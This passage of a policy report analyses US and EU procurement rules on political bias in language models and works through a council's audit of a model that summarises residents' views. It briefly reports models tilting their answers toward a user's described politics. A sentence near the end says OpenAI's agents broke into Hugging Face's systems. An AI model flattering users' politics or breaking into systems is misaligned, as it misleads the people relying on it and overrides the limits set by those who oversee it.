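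A contractor must report a material increase in bias within seven days of identifying it, so an agency could use the altered model for months if nobody checked for bias. The government's right to test the model helps only if someone at the agency has a suitable test and time to run it.

GSA's AI contract clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It doesn't cover models that a contractor uses only on its internal systems. A research company that used a model in-house to simulate survey answers and gave an agency only the final report might therefore fall outside the clause, even though those answers could influence the agency's decision.

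The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October. Harper reports that compliance with the two principles is mandatory, but that buying offices can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. The process depends heavily on documents from the vendor. One template helps buying offices choose which transparency requirements to impose, another tells vendors what documents to provide, and a third supplies contract language.

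| Rule | Does it require a bias test? | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | No, but agencies can request results | Vendor |
| Energy Department clause | Yes, with a yearly compliance check | Contractor |
| GSA clause | No, but the government can test at any time | Government |
| Pentagon guidance | Depends on the terms that the buying office selects | Vendor supplies the documents |

### When the user asks for a viewpoint

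Without the exception for judgments that the user has prompted, a model could break the rule by drafting arguments against a proposed regulation, even if an official had asked for them to prepare a reply. But a persona prompt is also a request for a viewpoint, and it often produces answers more extreme than those of the group being imitated.

Suppose that 55% of rural residents support a proposed rule, but when an official asks a model what share support it, the model answers 90%. The truth-seeking principle applies because this is a false answer to a factual question. Now suppose that the official instead tells the model to answer as a rural resident, runs the prompt 1,000 times and gets 900 answers in favour. The official gets the same wrong figure, but neither principle clearly covers the error, because the model hasn't made a factual claim and the official asked for the viewpoint.

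One could argue for a stricter reading, in which nobody prompted the extra 35 points because the official asked for rural residents' views, not an exaggeration of them. The word "intentionally" is an obstacle to this argument, because the exaggeration usually comes from training data or post-training, not from a developer's decision. An agency that wants accurate personas would be unwise to rely on this reading.

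The two agency clauses have a similar gap for viewpoints that users request. The Energy Department's neutrality duty covers the model's default behaviour, "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective", and GSA's clause refers to "unsolicited ideological content". However, both allow broader testing. The Energy Department's bias tests aren't limited to default answers, and GSA can test for any factor it chooses. Either agency could compare a model's persona answers with survey responses, although neither has to.

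The Energy Department's wording handles political sycophancy better than Vought's. When Fu, Meng and colleagues told models only what type of voter the user was, the models' comments moved toward that type's politics. A description of the user isn't an explicit request for a perspective, so the department's neutrality duty should still apply. Under Vought's wording, a vendor could argue that the description had "prompted" the slant.

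The other half of the exception, for judgments "readily accessible" to the user, is even looser. The Executive Order tells the budget office to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A developer could therefore give a model an openly partisan instruction and perhaps comply by letting users read it. Disclosure helps an official who knows the instruction exists and can predict its effects, but even researchers find those effects hard to predict. Disclosure also doesn't address a lean that the developer hasn't found and so hasn't documented.

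### Self-testing and undefined neutrality

Critics of vendor self-evaluation have a strong case, because small choices in a test can change its result. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, changing the grader moved the pass rate by 11 points, so a vendor could pass or fail an agency's threshold depending on the grader it picked. Either choice of grader might count as "reasonably designed" under the Energy Department's clause.

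The government has practical reasons for relying on vendors. Vought notes that agencies often buy through resellers and that the company closest to the original developer usually has the most information. A vendor can also examine training data and internal safeguards that it wouldn't want to hand over. These reasons justify asking for the vendor's results, but they don't explain why the minimum package includes no independent check.

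Companies that resell or integrate models have a different objection. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, writing for firms that sell to the government, argues in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that integrators generally can't guarantee the neutrality of someone else's model. GSA's "reasonable efforts" standard partly meets this objection, but a contractor could then comply while supplying a slanted model, as long as it had tried to avoid the slant. The agency could still stop using the model.

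The June draft let GSA run unannounced tests with benchmarks that it didn't have to disclose unless it used the results against a contractor, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to disclose how it would evaluate models. GSA could publish its definitions, scoring rules and some sample questions so that vendors can challenge a bad test, and withhold the other questions so that vendors can't train on them.

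Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* points out that the March draft of the clause gave DEI as an example of a forbidden dogma but offered no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The government could therefore have treated a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological, even though some state laws increasingly require such tests. The June draft dropped the DEI example, but Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to parts of it, including the principles.

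The final wording has reassured some critics. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who thinks the changes show how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request, although the clause no longer lists them. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but says she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label content ideological to reject a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final wording leaves less room for such abuse than earlier drafts did, but that an official could still try to pressure a vendor.

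A GSA spokesperson said that the revisions clarified definitions and contractors' obligations. The revisions added definitions of several kinds of open model and of government data, but critics were asking what counts as ideological. Researchers have proposed measurable standards, such as equal treatment of paired prompts or equal approval from both sides. Each is open to dispute, but with any of them a vendor would know in advance what it had to achieve. Without such a standard, a change of administration could change which answers count as neutral even if the contract and the model stayed the same.

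### European rules on elections and large platforms

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Campaign software whose output voters don't see directly, such as a tool for planning canvassing routes, falls outside this category. The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

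From then on, providers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. The Act doesn't name poor representation of a party's supporters as one of these biases. A lawyer might argue that it counts, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination over political opinions, but the Act doesn't require systems to match any group's views.

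Whether the category applies depends on the provider's intention, which regulators judge from material such as instructions and advertising. A chatbot sold to persuade undecided voters would be covered. A general-purpose chatbot that voters consult probably would not be, even though the Dutch data protection authority found that such chatbots gave seriously skewed voting advice. An AI voting guide is harder to classify, because its developer could say it informs voters without trying to influence them.

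The Act also has the weakness of relying on self-evaluation, since providers of election systems can carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including technical documentation and a public summary of their training content, but they don't have to publish a test of political neutrality.

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties, including outside audits, to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Every year they must assess the risks their services pose, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An independent organisation must audit them at least once a year at their expense. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related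 to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

These audits could cover a model that moderates posts on a designated platform, or a chatbot built into one, such as Grok on X. Auditors check whether the company has met its legal duties, and they may not have to test how the model represents conservatives or treats abuse of each party's supporters. The audit requirement applies to a standalone chatbot only if the Commission designates it.

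None of these rules would normally apply to a polling company that sells simulated survey answers to a business, because it isn't selling to the US government, doesn't intend to influence votes, and doesn't run a large platform. If its model misrepresents a group, the buyer will have to find the error without help from a regulator.

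## What an audit should test before high-stakes use

US and European rules rarely require anyone to check whether a model represents a group accurately, so the buyer usually has to decide what to test. Suppose a town council plans to build 600 homes on the edge of town, and its planning officers want a language model to summarise how homeowners near the site and private renters across the town would receive the plan. If the summaries are wrong, the council could redesign the scheme around objections that few people hold and overlook more common ones.

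### What published frameworks recommend

Existing frameworks give the council principles but no test for this use. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is for anyone who designs, buys or runs AI products. It includes questions for finding a project's risks and a record of how the team treats each one, according to *Purpose of the Toolkit*, from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO). CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) recommends that teams choose tests according to the type of system, its use and the level of risk.

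Technical guidance focuses on running tests properly. In the US, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft voluntary guidelines for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, the two things the council most needs to know.

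The closest guidance on viewpoint matching comes from the researchers Wu and Bodhwani, who propose a minimum reporting standard. Under it, an auditor would state the aim, the human reference group and how its members were sampled, how people and the model gave their answers, and which measure tests the claim. Results for subgroups should include sample sizes and uncertainty. The standard does not set a passing score.

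No standards body has endorsed a sequence of tests for viewpoint matching. The sequence, measures and thresholds in the council example are inferences from the evidence on how such tests go wrong.

### The use, the groups and the worst errors

The council first writes down what officers will do with the summaries. Officers will use them to prepare for public meetings and won't count them as responses to the consultation. To prepare, they need to know the range of objections and roughly how common each one is, so testing only whether the model picks each group's majority answer would not be enough.

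The groups need definitions that a survey can apply, such as "homeowners within a mile of the site" and "adults who rent privately in the town". "Opponents of the plan" wouldn't work, because the label already gives the model the group's view.

The council then lists unacceptable errors, which include reversing a group's majority view, leaving out an objection that at least 10% of a group holds, inventing an objection, and serving one group much worse than the other. Members of both groups help write the list, since officers may not know which mistakes would do the most damage.

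Settling these points first prevents the council from relying on a test of something else, such as how well a model matches a Reddit forum. It doesn't help people nobody thought to name, such as families waiting for social housing, who may care more about the plan than either named group does.

### A survey of the people themselves

The council then needs a human reference that is independent of the benchmark and the model. It surveys a random sample of each group, with open questions before multiple-choice ones, because people can't choose an option that the questionnaire leaves out. The open answers also record people's reasons. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a model can match how often people give an answer without capturing why they give it. A summary might correctly report that most renters dislike the plan but give noise as the reason when they are worried about rents.

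For the main score, the model estimates what percentage of each group agrees with each statement in a set, such as "The town needs more flats". It gets a point if its estimate is within ten percentage points of the survey figure. If 100 people from a group rate each statement, the survey figure has a standard error of up to five points, so even a perfect model would miss on as many as one statement in 20.

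Officers can put some survey answers in the prompt as examples, as long as the auditor tests the model on statements that aren't in those examples.

This step exposes stereotypes and errors in silver labels. It can't capture the views of people who don't answer surveys, or opinions that change after a local campaign.

A council that has already surveyed its residents and has only one plan to consider should use the survey instead of a model's predictions of what they think. The audit is worth doing only if the council will use the model on many later plans, or if several councils share the survey. In that case, some of the test statements should concern plans unlike the ones used to set up the system.

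### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the model is right on about 65% of statements for each group, and the council wants to detect a five-point gap between the groups. By the usual standard, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each group has its own set of statements, the number needed per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

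where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and d is the gap. With both accuracies near 0.65, this is 7.84 × 0.455 / 0.0025, or about 1,430 statements per group.

STEER-BENCH is far smaller. It averages about 93 questions per community before discards, so the margin of error on one community's score is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 93), or about ten points. If two communities' scores are unrelated, the smallest gap it can reliably detect between them is about 20 points. For r/democrats and r/republicans, which have about 54 questions each, the smallest detectable gap is about 26 points.

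An audit can need fewer statements if it uses the same ones for both groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for comparing two models, and the mathematics is the same for two groups. Some statements are hard for both groups and others are easy for both, and taking the difference between groups on each statement removes that shared variation. If r is the correlation between the model's results for the two groups, the number of statements needed becomes about 1,430 × (1 − r).

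| Design | Statements for a five-point gap | Statements for a ten-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate statements for each group | 1,430 per group | 360 per group |
| Same statements, r = 0 | 1,430 | 360 |
| Same statements, r = 0.5 | 715 | 180 |
| Same statements, r = −0.3 | 1,860 | 465 |

The case in the last row could occur in practice. When the two groups' correct answers differ, as they usually do in STEER-BENCH, a model that gives both groups the same answer pushes the correlation, r, below zero. The council should therefore estimate r in a small pilot.

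Asking the same question in ten wordings doesn't produce ten independent questions, because a model that misjudges renters' views on parking will probably do so in every wording. If n questions each have k wordings, and results for different wordings of a question correlate at r, they are worth about

nk / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent questions. At a correlation of 0.8, 100 questions in ten wordings are worth about 122 questions, not 1,000. Questions on the same topic cause a milder version of this problem, which affects STEER-BENCH because it has eight per topic. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

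*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all their wordings. It also cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Repeating questions still removes some random variation. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest gap that a 198-question test can detect falls from 13.2 points if each model answers each question once to 7.5 points if it answers ten times. By the same formula, further repetition would not bring that minimum below about 6.6 points, because the test still has only 198 questions.

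Surveying residents limits the council more than testing the model does. If each resident rates 30 statements, getting 100 ratings for each of 715 statements would take nearly 2,400 residents per group. The council therefore settles for detecting a ten-point gap, which takes 180 statements and 600 residents per group if r is 0.5.

### Pass and stop conditions

The council sets its conditions before anyone sees a result, so that nobody can lower the standard to suit the score. It must not treat "no significant gap" as proof that the groups fare equally, because a test with very few questions would rarely find a significant gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence bounds instead. The tester decides in advance how large a difference is tolerable, and the system passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

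This standard is harder to meet. With 180 shared statements, the margin of error on the gap is about seven points, so the system can pass a ten-point limit only if the measured gap is under three points. Even a system with no real gap would pass only about 60% of the time. Using 240 statements would raise that to about 80%, so the council makes that change and also increases the survey to 800 residents per group.

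| Measure | Pass | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates within ten points of the survey | The model beats the officers' own guesses for both groups | The officers beat the model for either group |
| Gap between the groups | The 95% interval lies wholly within ten points of zero | The interval lies wholly beyond ten points |
| Objections held by at least 10% of a group | Each appears in at least 90% of summaries | Any is missing from more than half |
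| Summaries that reverse a majority view | None in 300 | One or more |

The officers make their guesses before they see the survey or the model's estimates. Unlike a fixed pass mark, their score shows what the council would lose by not using the model.

If an audit finds no reversals in 300 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, since the upper limit after n attempts with no errors is about 3/n. If the checker detects only half of all reversals, the limit rises to about 2%. The result also applies only to the plans that the auditor tested, so running one plan 300 times is weak evidence about other plans.

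If a result falls between the two columns, the council runs one more round, whose size it fixed in advance. Adding statements until the system passes would give a poor system repeated chances to pass by luck. Conditions fixed in advance can still be poorly chosen, and residents could reasonably dispute the choice of ten points.

### Testing the system that officers will use

The auditor tests the complete system through the council's own account, with its standing instructions, the planning documents and requests that officers have typed. A published score for the underlying model is a poor substitute because instructions can change the model's answers so much. The auditor also varies the wording of the requests and compares any model grader's judgments with those of readers from both groups.

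Bućan and colleagues distinguish a model's starting position, which the person writing the instructions can change, from limits that prompting can't remove. Officers may be able to fix summaries that favor homeowners because of the council's prompt, but they probably need a different model if the current one persistently refuses to describe a group's views.

An audit should report refusals and neutral answers separately. In the same study, the share of neutral answers without a persona ranged from 6.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 81.6% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview, so a score that ignored them would have covered most of Gemini's answers but few of Qwen's. The researchers recorded refusals and unreadable replies as missing rather than neutral. The council should do the same, and also count summaries that were cut short.

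Testing the real system reveals faults in its prompt and its documents that a general benchmark would miss. It can't cover requests that officers think of later, or show how a hurried councillor will read a careful summary.

The auditor reports each group's results separately, because an average could hide a large gap between groups. This won't reveal differences within a group. If a tenth of the 800 renters are over 65, only about ten of them will have rated each statement, too few to show whether the model represents older renters.

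Comparing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. Six groups make 15 pairs, and if the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their ranking were supported only when the analysis paired the models' results by question and corrected for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that applies such a correction to every pair, including pairs the user might prefer not to report.

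An audit should also test for side effects. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to match a group can make it less accommodating in style but more compliant in substance, so the audit should score these effects separately. A better match doesn't necessarily bring worse side effects. Direct preference optimisation improved the match most but caused smaller shifts in the harmful directions than supervised fine-tuning did.

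The council only prompts its model, but it can make a similar check by asking factual questions about the plan, such as how many homes will be affordable, with and without the instruction to describe each group's views. This test will detect whether the model overstates traffic figures when it describes homeowners' concerns, but it won't detect effects that nobody thought to measure.

Finally, the council repeats the audit whenever the model, the instructions or the documents change. The old and new versions answer the same 240 statements, and if their results correlate at 0.8, the test can detect a change of about 5.5 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds a useful control by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much difference chance alone produces. Repeating the test doesn't measure whether residents have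 changed their minds, so the survey also needs an expiry date.

### Who should audit, and with what access

Officers who chose the model have a reason to want it to pass. The UK toolkit calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team", but Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) object in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the toolkit doesn't say how independent the testers must be. They propose grading three things from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

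Suppose the council pays a consultancy (grade 2), which scores the summaries with a model from the same family as the one that wrote them (grade 0) and relies on the vendor's logs (grade 1). The audit gets the lowest of these grades, 0. If people recheck the important scores, the shared-technology grade rises to 3, and the audit gets a 1 because of the logs. The rule is severe, since only raising the lowest grade can improve the result, but it stops a council from presenting an outside consultancy as proof of independence.

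Adding more model graders helps less than it seems to. The formula for repeated wordings also applies to graders: if their mistakes correlate at 0.5, no number of them provides more information than two independent graders. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine graders from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. They also warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance".

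*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers safety and security audits of leading AI companies, recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. It also recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company has picked. A town council could require the disclosures and let auditors choose the measures at little expense.

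How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and tested how well a simulated auditor could estimate the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups. More queries typically reduced the auditor's error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal activations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The classifiers were simple programs with five inputs, and the study measured gaps in their predictions, not their accuracy. Still, asking more questions should be the best way to measure a gap in outputs in the council's audit, because the auditor can observe those outputs directly.

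In another of their experiments, however, access to internal activations clearly helped an auditor detect cheating. The developer sometimes reported the classifier's answer to a different input, and an auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than guessing. A vendor could also cheat by giving the auditor a better model than the one it sells. The council has a simpler defence against this, which is to have the auditor test through an ordinary council account without telling the vendor.

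Vendors may resist even that. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho. Before signing the contract, the council should therefore secure the right to test and to publish its findings.

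### Affected groups and secret questions

Besides answering surveys, the renters and homeowners whom the model describes can suggest statements, point out leading questions and judge whether the summaries are fair to them. The council should pay them for this work. It should also recruit some at random rather than only through a residents' association, which may consist largely of homeowners.

Organisations can take part at the national level by commenting on draft guidance, as civil rights and civil society groups did by signing the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Commenting on general guidance is useful, but it doesn't give anyone a say in what counts as an unacceptable error in a particular town.

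The council also has to decide how much of the test to publish, since vendors can train on published questions. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has launched a programme that evaluates models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that process images as well as text.

Complete secrecy could let a biased question go unnoticed, so the council publishes the method, the pass conditions, the results for each group and some sample statements. It shows the remaining statements in confidence to a few members of both groups. The hidden set must contain all 240 statements needed for the calculation, not counting the published samples. Each test sends the hidden statements to the vendor's computers, so they become less secret with use. The council can publish old statements after replacing them, which lets outsiders check past audits.

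### Uses to refuse whatever the score

Some uses may be wrong even if the model makes no mistakes. Chen and colleagues say that STEER-BENCH shouldn't be used to build systems that impersonate real individuals, simulate communities without transparency or manipulate public opinion. A high score doesn't justify these uses, because a model that represents renters perfectly would also write more convincing fake letters from renters.

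In a public consultation, residents have an interest in being heard as well as in having their views predicted correctly. Someone who speaks at a meeting can raise a problem that nobody had considered, change a neighbour's mind or hold a councillor to a promise. Residents would lose those opportunities if the council replaced the meeting with a simulation, even an accurate one.

Accuracy about groups also doesn't justify judgements about individuals. If 70% of nearby homeowners oppose the plan and a model estimates that figure correctly, an officer who treats every homeowner as an opponent will still be wrong about 30% of them.

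One argument against banning uses outright is that a flawed summary from a model may be better than the alternative. Small groups often get no survey, and officers guess at their views from the few people who attend meetings. Bans also depend on categories that are hard to apply, since the same summary can help a council answer residents' concerns or neutralise their opposition. A rule against all simulation of communities would prevent officers from using a model to prepare for meetings, as well as preventing its use to write fake letters.

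These arguments are persuasive when the main danger is error, because an audit can then compare the model with the officers' guesses. They are much weaker when the harm comes from deception or from denying people a hearing, because greater accuracy reduces neither. The council can therefore use a system that passes the audit to prepare for meetings, if it labels the summaries as written by a model. It should not count simulated views as consultation responses, use them to infer what a named resident thinks, or publish comments in residents' names.
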